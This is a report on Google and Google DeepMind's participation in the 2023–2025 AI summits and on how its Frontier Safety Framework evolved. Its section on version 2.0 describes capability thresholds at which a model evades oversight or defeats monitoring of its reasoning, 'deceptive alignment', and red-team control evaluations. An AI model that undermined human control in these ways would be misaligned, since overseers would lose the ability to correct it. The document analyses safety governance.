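# Google and Google DeepMind leaders at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

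## Google's leaders at the Bletchley summit, November 2023

Between November 2023 and February 2025, governments held three international summits on AI. The United Kingdom hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The Bletchley summit focused on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Google builds such models, and its leaders took part in all three summits.

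Most of that work happens at Google DeepMind. DeepMind was founded as an independent company in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023, Google merged it with the in-house unit that had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models (Business Insider, *Lila Ibrahim helps run Google's AI 'engine room'*, 2024). Google belongs to a holding company, Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai was chief executive of both. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, was chief executive of the merged lab during all three summits (his post changed in 2026). Lila Ibrahim was its chief operating officer; by August 2026, Fortune (2026) was calling her chief AI readiness officer. Tom Lue, who matters more at the later summits, was the lab's general counsel and head of governance (Semafor, *Google releases new AI safety framework*, 2025).

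### What Hassabis and Ibrahim said beforehand

Hassabis called for caution before the summit. At a talk in Toronto on 24 October 2023, he said AI was too important for "the typical Silicon Valley thing of moving fast and breaking things", and he compared the field to the wild west. The Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at ‘a pivotal moment in human history’* (2023) adds that he had just told The Guardian that people should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. He also complained of hype about AI, but three days after the talk his own lab told the British government that it expected a new generation of models with abilities far beyond those of existing ones.

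In May 2023, Hassabis had already signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Ibrahim signed it too, and TNW (2023) counted more than 350 signatories in all. The statement gives no probability of extinction, and when Fortune asked Ibrahim for one three years later, she would say only "It's not zero". Before the summit, Hassabis discussed both possible extinction and AI's promise for science in an interview with Evan Davis, BBC Radio 4's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*.

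IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reports that Demis Hassabis wanted international bodies for AI similar to the IPCC and CERN. The IPCC, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, gathers scientists to assess published research and report to governments. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly, so a CERN for AI would do research itself. Neither model includes the power to inspect a company or hold back a product. The usual comparison for that role in 2023 was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. All three comparisons were being discussed that year, according to *DeepMind: Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that introduced a DeepMind paper on what such institutions might do.

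Bletchley produced a modest version of the IPCC idea. Countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Sunak (2023) named the climate panel as the inspiration in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, had made the same suggestion before Hassabis did, so it would be a stretch to credit him with the report.

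Ibrahim had made a plainer case in September at the CogX technology event in London, where she called for regulation and said no one country could handle safety alone. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, also spoke at the event, which TechInformed covered. She invited AI developers to set out plans for "responsible capability scaling" and said such plans should become as common as smoke alarms in kitchens.

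### The written answer of 27 October

That invitation was a formal request, and the companies' replies appeared five days before the summit. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* explains that responsible capability scaling would require a company to state in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify if it finds them, and at what level of dangerous ability it would slow down or pause. The government also published its own suggested practices and noted that companies had no obligation to adopt them.

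Google DeepMind (2023) described its reply as covering seven areas. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine:

- responsible capability scaling
- model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker
- reporting and sharing information about models
- security, including protection of model weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model)
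- a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- identifiers for AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- monitoring for misuse
- controls and audits on training data

The mismatch matters little because the reply's headings cover all nine areas. Google DeepMind combined vulnerability reports and misuse monitoring under one heading and added a section on beneficial uses.

Much of the reply describes review procedures that already existed. When researchers at Google DeepMind proposed or updated a model, a dedicated team checked whether it might raise ethical or safety concerns. If so, that team and the developers wrote a standard assessment of risks, benefits and planned safeguards, and revised it as the work went on. The assessment and test results then went to an internal body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of the lab's senior leaders that had met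 regularly for more than five years. The council recommended whether to continue developing or deploying the model, and on what conditions. A later Google DeepMind page, *Responsibility & Safety*, names the council's co-chairs as Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. Google had a separate Responsible AI Council of senior executives for novel and high-risk cases.

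Testing for dangerous abilities was at an earlier stage. For language models already in use, Google DeepMind mostly tested for harmful content and unfair treatment of groups of people. It was still developing tests in four other domains: biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. It thought current models were unlikely to need the new tests, but wanted the tests ready for later models.

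In its reply, the lab acknowledged that such tests can be weak. Abilities may jump from one generation of models to the next, and a test score stops measuring what it was meant to measure once developers aim at it. Somebody also has to decide what result counts as safe enough. The lab called this a normative decision that "needs to be taken in a legitimate way", but did not propose who should take it.

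Google DeepMind said it was exploring a scheme in which each frontier model would have a risk category with its own recommended safeguards. Before training, staff would assign a provisional category by comparing the model's projected performance with that of similar models already assessed, leaving a margin for error. During training, they would check that the model was not performing much better than projected, and models in some categories would get safeguards at this point. After training, the safeguards for the provisional category would apply by default. A team that wanted to loosen them would have to ask an expert committee, which would consider test results, red-teaming and advice from specialists in the relevant field. For the riskier categories, the lab mentioned strict information security, tracking of every deployed copy so that it could withdraw them, and internal review before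 anyone extended the model's abilities.

Much of this reappears in the Frontier Safety Framework, the rules on severe risks that Google DeepMind published in May 2024. The framework kept the principle that safeguards should get stronger as measured ability increases, the domain-by-domain analysis of harm, and the emphasis on protecting model weights from theft. It tied these to ability thresholds within each domain, whereas the 2023 sketch had sorted whole models into categories.

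The 2023 reply does not fully meet the government's own definition of responsible scaling, because its section on the subject sets no level of ability at which Google DeepMind would slow down or pause. It says instead that the lab would be "restrained and cautious" where evidence is thin and uncertainty high. The reply's firmest limits are restated from Google's 2018 AI Principles, which ruled out four kinds of application, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google dropped those exclusions in February 2025.

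### Who attended, and what they said

The UK Government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names organisations but not individuals. It lists Google and Google DeepMind separately, so presumably someone came from the parent company as well as from the lab. Hassabis was there. Discerning Data's *Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a post on a law firm's blog, names him among the industry leaders, along with Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The session summaries do not name Ibrahim, Pichai, Lue or James Manyika, the senior Google executive responsible for AI's effects on society, and no record of remarks by any of them at Bletchley has surfaced.

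On the first day, Google DeepMind joined OpenAI and Anthropic in roundtables on risk thresholds, safety assessments and accountability, according to TechRepublic's *UK AI Safety Summit*. Those were the topics of the fifth roundtable, which Donelan chaired. The chairs' summaries, which the UK Government published as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), attribute nothing to any individual, so they don't show what Google DeepMind's representatives said. They do report the fifth group's conclusion that company safety policies were progressing but had to develop further "in months, not years", and that these policies were a baseline that could not replace government standards and regulation. This was a fairly direct comment on the documents the companies had published the previous Friday.

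Google DeepMind attended the sessions with political leaders on the second day, according to the Inquirer's report *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*. The UK Government's summaries for 2 November, also titled *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), again name no company speakers.

The remaining record is one paragraph from Hassabis in the UK Government's closing press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. He said that AI could help cure disease and address the climate crisis but would also bring new challenges, and that governments, industry and civil society would have to work together on "robust safety tests and evaluations". He welcomed Britain's new AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to test advanced models (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), but made no commitment there about access to Google's models.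 In the same release, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put slightly more emphasis on the government's role, calling its capacity to measure and monitor models "critical". Press-release quotations are poor evidence of what anyone argued at the summit.

In a post of 20 May 2024, on the eve of the Seoul summit, Lue, writing for Google DeepMind (2024), credited Bletchley with "concrete international action" and pointed to the Bletchley Declaration, the new safety institutes and the scientific report. The post did not list the testing agreement, which is a little odd because that was the only outcome that named Google.

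### The testing agreement of 2 November

Two texts came out of Bletchley, and people often confuse them. The Bletchley Declaration, of 1 November, is an agreement among the governments of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. Companies did not sign it, but a passage reproduced in the blog post *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* assigns developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The governments "encourage" those developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous abilities.

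A smaller group reached the agreement on testing a day later. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. China did not attend that session and is not listed in the text. The participants agreed that developers should not be the only ones to assess the risks of new frontier models before and after deployment. Governments would make sure that models developed in their own countries were evaluated externally, especially for dangers to national security and public safety, and would share the results with other countries where they could do so safely. Britain's institute aimed to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024.

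The wording of the UK Government's text hardly binds the parties. They "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, governments would "plan" to invest and cooperate "depending on their circumstances", and everyone shared an "ambition" to put the outcomes into practice. The text sets no date by which a company must hand over a model, does not define adequate access, and attaches no consequence to a release without outside testing. It also leaves unclear which government would test Google's models, because Google DeepMind is a London laboratory inside an American company and "developed within their countries" could mean the UK or the United States.

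Official descriptions of the deal were stronger than the jointly agreed text. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that the parties "agreed to state-led testing" before release, and that the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of the next iteration of their models. The chair also welcomed commitments from companies to let the British institute test models before deployment. Sunak went further in his speech, calling the agreement a landmark and saying the companies present had agreed to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. They may have done so in conversation, but the jointly agreed text contains no such promise. Anyone who later wanted to hold Google to one would have had to rely on the host's account of what Google had said.

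Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in the UK Government's closing release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". According to the UK Government's summary, several participants thought such commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Some suggested that governments might presume certain models dangerous until proven safe. Participants left these ideas for the later summits in South Korea and France.

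### Whether the companies shaped the agenda

Trade unions and civil society groups widely called the summit a "missed opportunity". Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reports that they objected in part to its focus on speculative future risks over harms that AI was already causing. The objection also reflected a suspicion about whose interests this focus served. When Hassabis and other executives signed the extinction statement in May, some newspapers had wondered whether they wanted publicity, or rules that would suit the large firms. Six months later, the government's summit took up much the same class of risk. Its discussion of company policy started from documents that the companies had written about themselves. UKTN (2023) counted 40 industry and related organisations among those invited, half of them with headquarters in the United States. Ministers also expressed their admiration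 openly. In a talk transcribed by Brookings (2023), Donelan praised Google DeepMind as a union of American enterprise and British invention whose models could save thousands of lives.

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, answered the complaint about focus in the UK Government's October release. He said the government had chosen frontier AI "very deliberately", because those models are the most capable. Sunak answered the complaint about influence with the testing plan, since companies should not "mark their own homework". The guest list also supports his case, with 46 academic and civil society bodies against 40 from industry. They include sharp critics of the large companies, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. No company executive chaired a roundtable. The fourth roundtable, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, dealt with present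 harms and concluded that existing frontier systems posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights". The chair closest to industry was Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, which Google DeepMind co-founded but whose partners also include civil society groups.

Attendance numbers are weak evidence of who persuaded whom, and because the summaries omit speakers' names, outsiders cannot trace any line of the conclusions to Google or anyone else. Still, the charge looks weaker for the first day, when critics took part and the published record included their concerns, than for the second. The parties to the testing statement were governments and the companies whose models were to be tested. No civil society organisation was a party, and the statement committed the companies to very little.

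## The Seoul commitments and the first Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024

Google DeepMind published its first set of rules on severe AI risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, on Friday 17 May 2024. The following Tuesday, at the AI Seoul Summit, Google promised to publish such rules. This was the most concrete of its promises there, and Google had already done it. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported the day the framework came out that the lab would discuss it in Seoul the next week.

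*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the new rules. The framework's acknowledgements list all three, along with Hassabis and Lue, among the seven people who led the work, and thank METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, for its expertise. Anthropic and OpenAI had published comparable documents in 2023.

### How version 1.0 worked

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* centres on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), levels of ability at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm unless its developer adds safeguards. To derive them, staff took a domain in which AI might do great damage, identified the main ways a model could cause harm there, and asked what minimum abilities it would need. In cybersecurity, for example, people with little skill can already attack poorly defended organisations. The lab set a CCL for models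 that could run such attacks by themselves, because automation would make the attacks much cheaper and allow them in bulk.

This method produced seven CCLs in four domains.

| Domain | CCL | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy level 1 | Acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Give a non-expert significant help with a known biological threat |
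| Biosecurity | Bio expert enablement level 1 | Give an expert significant help with a new and very severe one |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement level 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated attacks, for instance on national infrastructure |
| Machine learning R&D | Level 1 | Speed up AI research significantly, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
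| Machine learning R&D | Level 2 | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

A model's abilities include whatever it could do after foreseeable fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) or with scaffolding (software that lets it use tools and work through many steps). All seven CCLs concern misuse, including the autonomy level, which covers what people might do with a model that can copy itself. Google DeepMind left the danger of a model acting against humans to a later version of the framework. The research levels relate to misuse more indirectly, because anyone with a model that speeds up AI research might soon have models with the other dangerous abilities.

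The lab planned "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model was getting close to a CCL. Passing one is a warning that the model may reach the CCL before the next round of tests. The lab aimed to test whenever effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The lab roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

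Under Google DeepMind's rule, early warning evaluations should flag a model before it comes within six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical capability level (CCL). Since the tests are also spaced at sixfold increases in effective compute, at least one should fall within that range. Suppose the lab tests a model at effective compute C, then at 6C and 36C, and the model reaches a CCL at 30C, which nobody knows in advance. A test that could detect only the CCL itself would find nothing at 6C, and by 36C the model would already have crossed it. The evaluations therefore have to flag the model at 6C, when reaching the CCL would still take five times as much effective compute.

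If the tests work, the rule ensures a warning, but possibly with little notice. If the CCL were at 7C, the test at C could correctly find nothing, and the alarm at 6C would come only about 17% more compute before the CCL. The three-month rule covers models that improve without a large new training run. A model that stays near 6C through eight months of fine-tuning would be tested after months three and six.

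When a model passed, the lab would write a response plan based on the CCL, the test results and how it intended to deploy the model. The plan could draw on two scales of safeguards, whose numbers are unrelated to the "level 1" in the CCLs' names.

Security mitigations, which protect a model's weights from theft, have five levels. Level 0 is ordinary industry practice, such as multi-factor authentication. Level 1 tightens access controls and separates development models from production models. At level 2, most people outside the core research team can no longer access the weights without someone else's approval. At level 3, developers who still can must use hardened workstations that log their activity. At level 4, humans generally have no access to the weights.

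Deployment mitigations, which limit misuse of a model in service, have four levels. Level 0 is again the status quo, meaning safety training and general filters. Level 1 applies the industry's usual safeguards to the specific dangerous capability. At level 2, the lab sets a limit on how often the safeguards may fail, and releases the model only after a red team has confirmed that they stay within it. Level 3 would give high confidence that nobody could access the capability, but the lab said that how to achieve this technically was an open research problem.

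If a model triggered the alarm before suitable safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise test for that CCL. The aim was to prevent any model from reaching a CCL without appropriate security, or being deployed at a CCL without appropriate deployment safeguards. A more precise test is a sensible response to a crude alarm, but it would also let the lab continue working, and the lab set no time limit on this.

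### Criticism of version 1.0

Google DeepMind called the framework "exploratory", expected to revise it substantially, and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. Dragan and colleagues added that present-day models could not yet pose these risks. Albergotti found the work encouraging but light on technical detail, and doubted that anyone yet knew whether the technology to make it succeed existed.

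An online review, *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, was harsher. It thanked the lab for publishing anything, since people can criticise and improve even an incomplete plan, but agreed with another critic, Zach Stein-Perlman, that the document was "weak and unambitious".

Part of the complaint was about the gap between tests. Anthropic had said it would test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI at every twofold increase. Over a 36-fold increase, OpenAI would run five further tests and Google DeepMind two. Google DeepMind only aimed to test this often, and the word "commit" does not appear in its framework. Testing less often also meant relying more on the assumption that abilities grow smoothly with compute. The lab had warned in its October 2023 answer to the British government that they may jump.

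The reviewer also thought the thresholds were far too high, and described several of the CCLs as a "five alarm fire". Whether they are too high depends on which safeguards would be in place by then, which version 1.0 does not specify. "We have mitigation levels, but we have no mitigation plans," the reviewer wrote. This seems the most serious criticism. The lab had not assigned a security or deployment level to any CCL, so outsiders could not tell what it would do if a model came close to one, such as cyber enablement. It did list that work as still to come, and calling the framework exploratory is a fair defence of a gap it had disclosed, but a weaker defence of the sixfold interval.

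The reviewer found it strange that no CCL covered persuasion, for which the lab already had tests. A reader replied that the chosen domains were much more likely to lead to extreme harm. The reviewer was too generous in crediting the lab with a promise to halt if safeguards were late, overlooking the alternative of "additional protocols".

### Lue's proposals, 20 May

*Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (Lue, 2024), published the day before the summit opened, set out what Google DeepMind wanted from the summits. It briefly mentioned the new framework as a contribution to shared ways of managing risk, and made three main proposals.

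The interim edition of the international scientific report on AI safety had just appeared, and Lue wanted the report to become permanent if it proved successful, "loosely modeled" on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Hassabis had made a similar suggestion before Bletchley. In Seoul, governments resolved to support future editions and expected the next one in time for the summit in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They did not give the report the permanent status Lue wanted.

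He also wanted common standards for testing, and suggested that the summit could start by agreeing a roadmap for developing and standardising tests of frontier models. He warned that a patchwork of national regimes could harm both safety and innovation. A company that sells the same model in many countries has an obvious commercial interest in common standards, although the argument may still be right. Governments moved some way towards them. Ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent for their AI safety institutes to work as a network, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

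Finally, Lue asked that the summits keep a "unique focus on frontier safety", so as not to duplicate other international work. But the hosts were already broadening the agenda. South Korea had added innovation and inclusivity, and the think tank CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that this diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive. French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at their summit.

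### The commitments of 21 May

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the summit's first day. They included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies had joined by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

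The commitments are voluntary. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* says this applies "where they have not done so already", and Google had already published one. Companies may change their approach later if they tell the public and give reasons.

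The full text, reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Paragraphs I to V cover managing risk, VI accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII openness to outsiders. The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. For Google this means the United States, a point the Bletchley testing agreement had left unclear.

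Paragraph I commits companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Version 1.0's test schedule largely met this commitment, but it was based on compute and months of fine-tuning, and the lab stated no separate rule requiring tests before each release.

Under paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, a company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitors how close its models are to them. Thresholds may be based on a model's abilities, so Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) qualify, and its early warning evaluations are a way to measure how close a model is to reaching them. Google DeepMind had also given a reason for each CCL, as the paragraph requires. Companies should set their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including home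 governments "as appropriate". Version 1.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework credits METR's expertise but mentions no government contribution.

Paragraph III covers how a company will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within its thresholds. The lab had listed possible safeguards in some detail but did not yet have plans matching them to each CCL.

Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise. A company must explain what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. In the extreme, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. The hold in version 1.0 comes close, but the Seoul wording is firmer because it is a commitment and makes no allowance for a model's benefits once the risk is too high. Dragan and colleagues, by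 contrast, had written that mitigation plans should consider the overall balance of benefits and risks. How strict the promise is still depends on each company, which sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

Paragraph V, on continued investment in this work, is easy to satisfy, and Google DeepMind could point to its Frontier Safety Team and a list of research still to do. Paragraph VI requires companies to assign roles, responsibilities and resources, but Version 1.0 has almost nothing on this. It does not specify who decides whether a model has passed an evaluation or who may lift a hold, and it omits the review councils the lab had described to the British government in 2023.

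Under paragraph VII, companies commit to report publicly on how they carry out the other commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share more detailed information with trusted actors such as their home governments. Google DeepMind had published its framework but had not committed to publish test results or to announce when a model triggered an alarm. It was "exploring internal policies" on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies". The 2025 dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned this kind of reporting.

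Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their frameworks. Google DeepMind had written only that it would explore how to involve independent third parties, which may have been enough to meet this requirement because the wording allows for no outside involvement.

The commitments include no outside check on compliance and no penalty for breaking them. Bengio, who led the scientific report, welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department about mandatory rules, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from April that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's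 institute the early access to models agreed around Bletchley, though it does not name the three.

### Who represented Google in Seoul

Hassabis took part by video, and Lue attended in person. Their names come from press reports because the UK government's official list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes "Google/Google DeepMind" but no individuals.

The leaders' session on 21 May was virtual. Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* names eleven business participants, including Hassabis. A Korea Herald report, Daum's *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024), also counts eleven participants from the private sector, so the list is probably complete. Neither Pichai nor Ibrahim is on it, and neither appears in the press reports of the next day's session.

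What Hassabis said is unknown. According to CSIS, companies used the session to present the safety measures they had taken, so he may well have described the new framework, but the Korea Herald quoted only the heads of Samsung and Naver. Financial News' *Korea Has the Potential to Become a Global Hub for Manufacturing* (2026) describes his April 2026 trip as his first to the country in ten years, so he did not travel to Seoul in May 2024. Around the time of the 2026 trip, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it would work with South Korea's AI safety institute and linked this to its Seoul commitments.

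Lue and Jason Kwon of OpenAI joined the ministers' session on 22 May, according to the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024). In his one published comment from the summit, which appeared in the British press release on the commitments, Lue said the commitments would help establish "important best practices" among leading developers and that the agreement showed the value of "focused international Safety Summits". The hosts had just widened the summit's agenda, and the word "focused" repeated the request he had made on Monday.

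That Wednesday, Google also joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which 14 companies announced at a forum alongside the summit. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) describes a voluntary pledge to develop AI responsibly and share its benefits widely. Neither that report nor the news agency's account mentions risk thresholds or a deadline. Only the previous day's commitments include a promise to stop work on a model that is too dangerous.

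## The Paris summit and the second version of the framework, February 2025

On 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit opened, Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The same day, Google rewrote its AI Principles and dropped the list of uses it had promised since 2018 not to pursue. It announced both changes in one blog post, *Responsible AI*, without mentioning that it had dropped the list.

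### How version 2.0 worked

One reviewer of version 1.0 had complained that it had mitigation levels but no mitigation plans. In the second version, Google DeepMind partly addressed this by recommending a minimum level of security against theft of the model's weights for each Critical Capability Level (CCL) that concerns misuse. It also replaced its own security scale with one from RAND, an American research institute. The RAND scale runs from 1 to 5, with higher levels meant to stop more capable attackers.

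| CCL in version 2.0 | What a model at this level could do | Recommended safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Give a poorly resourced actor substantial help towards a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | RAND level 2 |
| Cyber autonomy 1 | Make attacks on weakly defended organisations drastically cheaper, for instance by automating them | RAND level 2 |
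| Cyber uplift 1 | Cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold, compared with 2024 AI tools | RAND level 2 |
| Machine learning R&D uplift 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially, for instance to twice its 2020–2024 rate | RAND level 3 |
| Machine learning R&D autonomy 1 | Fully automate AI research at a cost competitive with humans who use AI tools | RAND level 4 |
| Instrumental reasoning 1 | Evade basic oversight well enough that developers cannot rule out serious loss of control | Automated monitoring of its written reasoning |
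| Instrumental reasoning 2 | Do the same even when developers monitor its written reasoning | None yet |

The lab wanted the strongest security for models that speed up AI research, because a thief with enough computing power could use one to build more dangerous models. In cybersecurity, it thought better defences might offset some of the harm, which counted against burdensome precautions. It settled on level 2 security for models that could help people make CBRN weapons, because the people such a model would help have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a better-equipped thief could publish the weights for everyone, and the lab itself wrote that a leak could be "highly damaging".

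The second version of the framework replaced the four deployment levels of version 1.0 with a single procedure for misuse of deployed models. Staff develop safeguards for the dangerous ability, test how robust they are, and write a safety case, which is an assessable argument that the severe risks are now low enough. The model can go on general release only if a governance body inside the company reviews the safety case and finds it adequate. After release, red teams keep testing the safeguards and staff update the case. The procedure grew out of the old deployment level 2, so applying it to every misuse CCL tightened the framework. But the rule doesn't cover restricted trials, because it applies only to "general availability", which the lab defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions.

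Version 2.0 also added a risk that version 1.0 had left for later. Google DeepMind defined "deceptive alignment" as the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control, and gave no opinion on how likely it was. The two new CCLs concern instrumental reasoning, roughly the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. Below level 1, a developer can argue that the model could not seriously undermine human control even if it tried. Once that argument is no longer credible, the developer has to show that an automated monitor would catch the attempt, using a "control evaluation" in which a red team tries to defeat the monitor. If the monitor can no longer pass this test, the model has reached level 2, for which Google DeepMind was still researching a remedy.

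Helen King of Google DeepMind told Semafor that the new "reasoning" models might make this sort of oversight easier, because they show their working as pupils do in an exam. But the monitor depends on that working being an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Semafor's own commentary called deceptive models "nothing to lose sleep over".

In other ways, version 2.0 is looser than its predecessor. The lab removed the separate CCL for helping experts create a new and very severe biological threat. It also dropped its fixed intervals between tests and promised only to test the most powerful models "regularly". Tom Lue's comments to Semafor suggest a reason. He said that tests and safeguards had to evolve with models that improve by reasoning for longer while in use, and with agents that use tools. A schedule tied to training compute would miss such gains, which was a reason to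 drop the sixfold interval, but the lab did not replace it with another number. Lue also said that because Google was "at the forefront of the capabilities development", it had to be at the forefront of safety too.

The lab also wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains this as a collective-action problem, since one company's security does society little good if an equally capable model leaks from another. This is a sound argument for industry-wide standards but a weaker one for a company to relax its own, because each additional unprotected model gives thieves another target.

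### How far it answered the Seoul commitments

Google had already met the Seoul deadline, because it published version 1.0 before the deadline was set. The update brought the framework closer to the Seoul commitments in some respects. It matched safeguards to thresholds, at least for security, and named the internal councils that would approve a response plan when a model triggered an alert. It also credited several outside organisations with input, including METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI safety institute. The list includes no American government body, although the United States is Google's home government under the commitments.

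The framework fell further short on halting work. In Seoul, Google had committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below the threshold. Under version 2.0, the response plan in such a case "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold. The lab also did not promise to publish test results. It set a high bar for first warning governments, aiming to share information with them if a model reached a CCL and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety.

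The lab also reported that it had used the framework to evaluate Gemini 2.0, in line with its earlier aim of full implementation by early 2025. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* concluded that many of the companies that signed in Seoul had complied with their commitments. None of them presented its framework at the Paris event.

### The end of the list of excluded uses

Google's old principles named four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) had repeated them to the British government fifteen months earlier:

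- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Google still promised to consider whether benefits substantially outweigh risks and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it dropped the flat exclusions of weapons and of certain surveillance. Love, Solon and Alba (*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025) confirmed the deletion from screenshots of the old page. When they asked Google about it, a spokesperson sent them the blog post.

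James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis wrote that post, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). They argued that AI had turned from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had since published principles of their own. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that "supports national security". In its *AI Principles 2023 Progress Update*, Google had noted beside the list that "this list may evolve".

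Hassabis defended the decision in Paris the following week. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). In his view, capable models had become widely available and geopolitics had shifted. The availability of other models weakens the idea that Google could keep AI out of anyone's arsenal by abstaining, but it doesn't explain why Google should supply the AI itself. For that he needed the point about geopolitics, which he emphasized more in April. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he said the world had become "a much more dangerous place" and again denied that the principles had changed. That denial is hard to reconcile with the deletion of two of the four exclusions.

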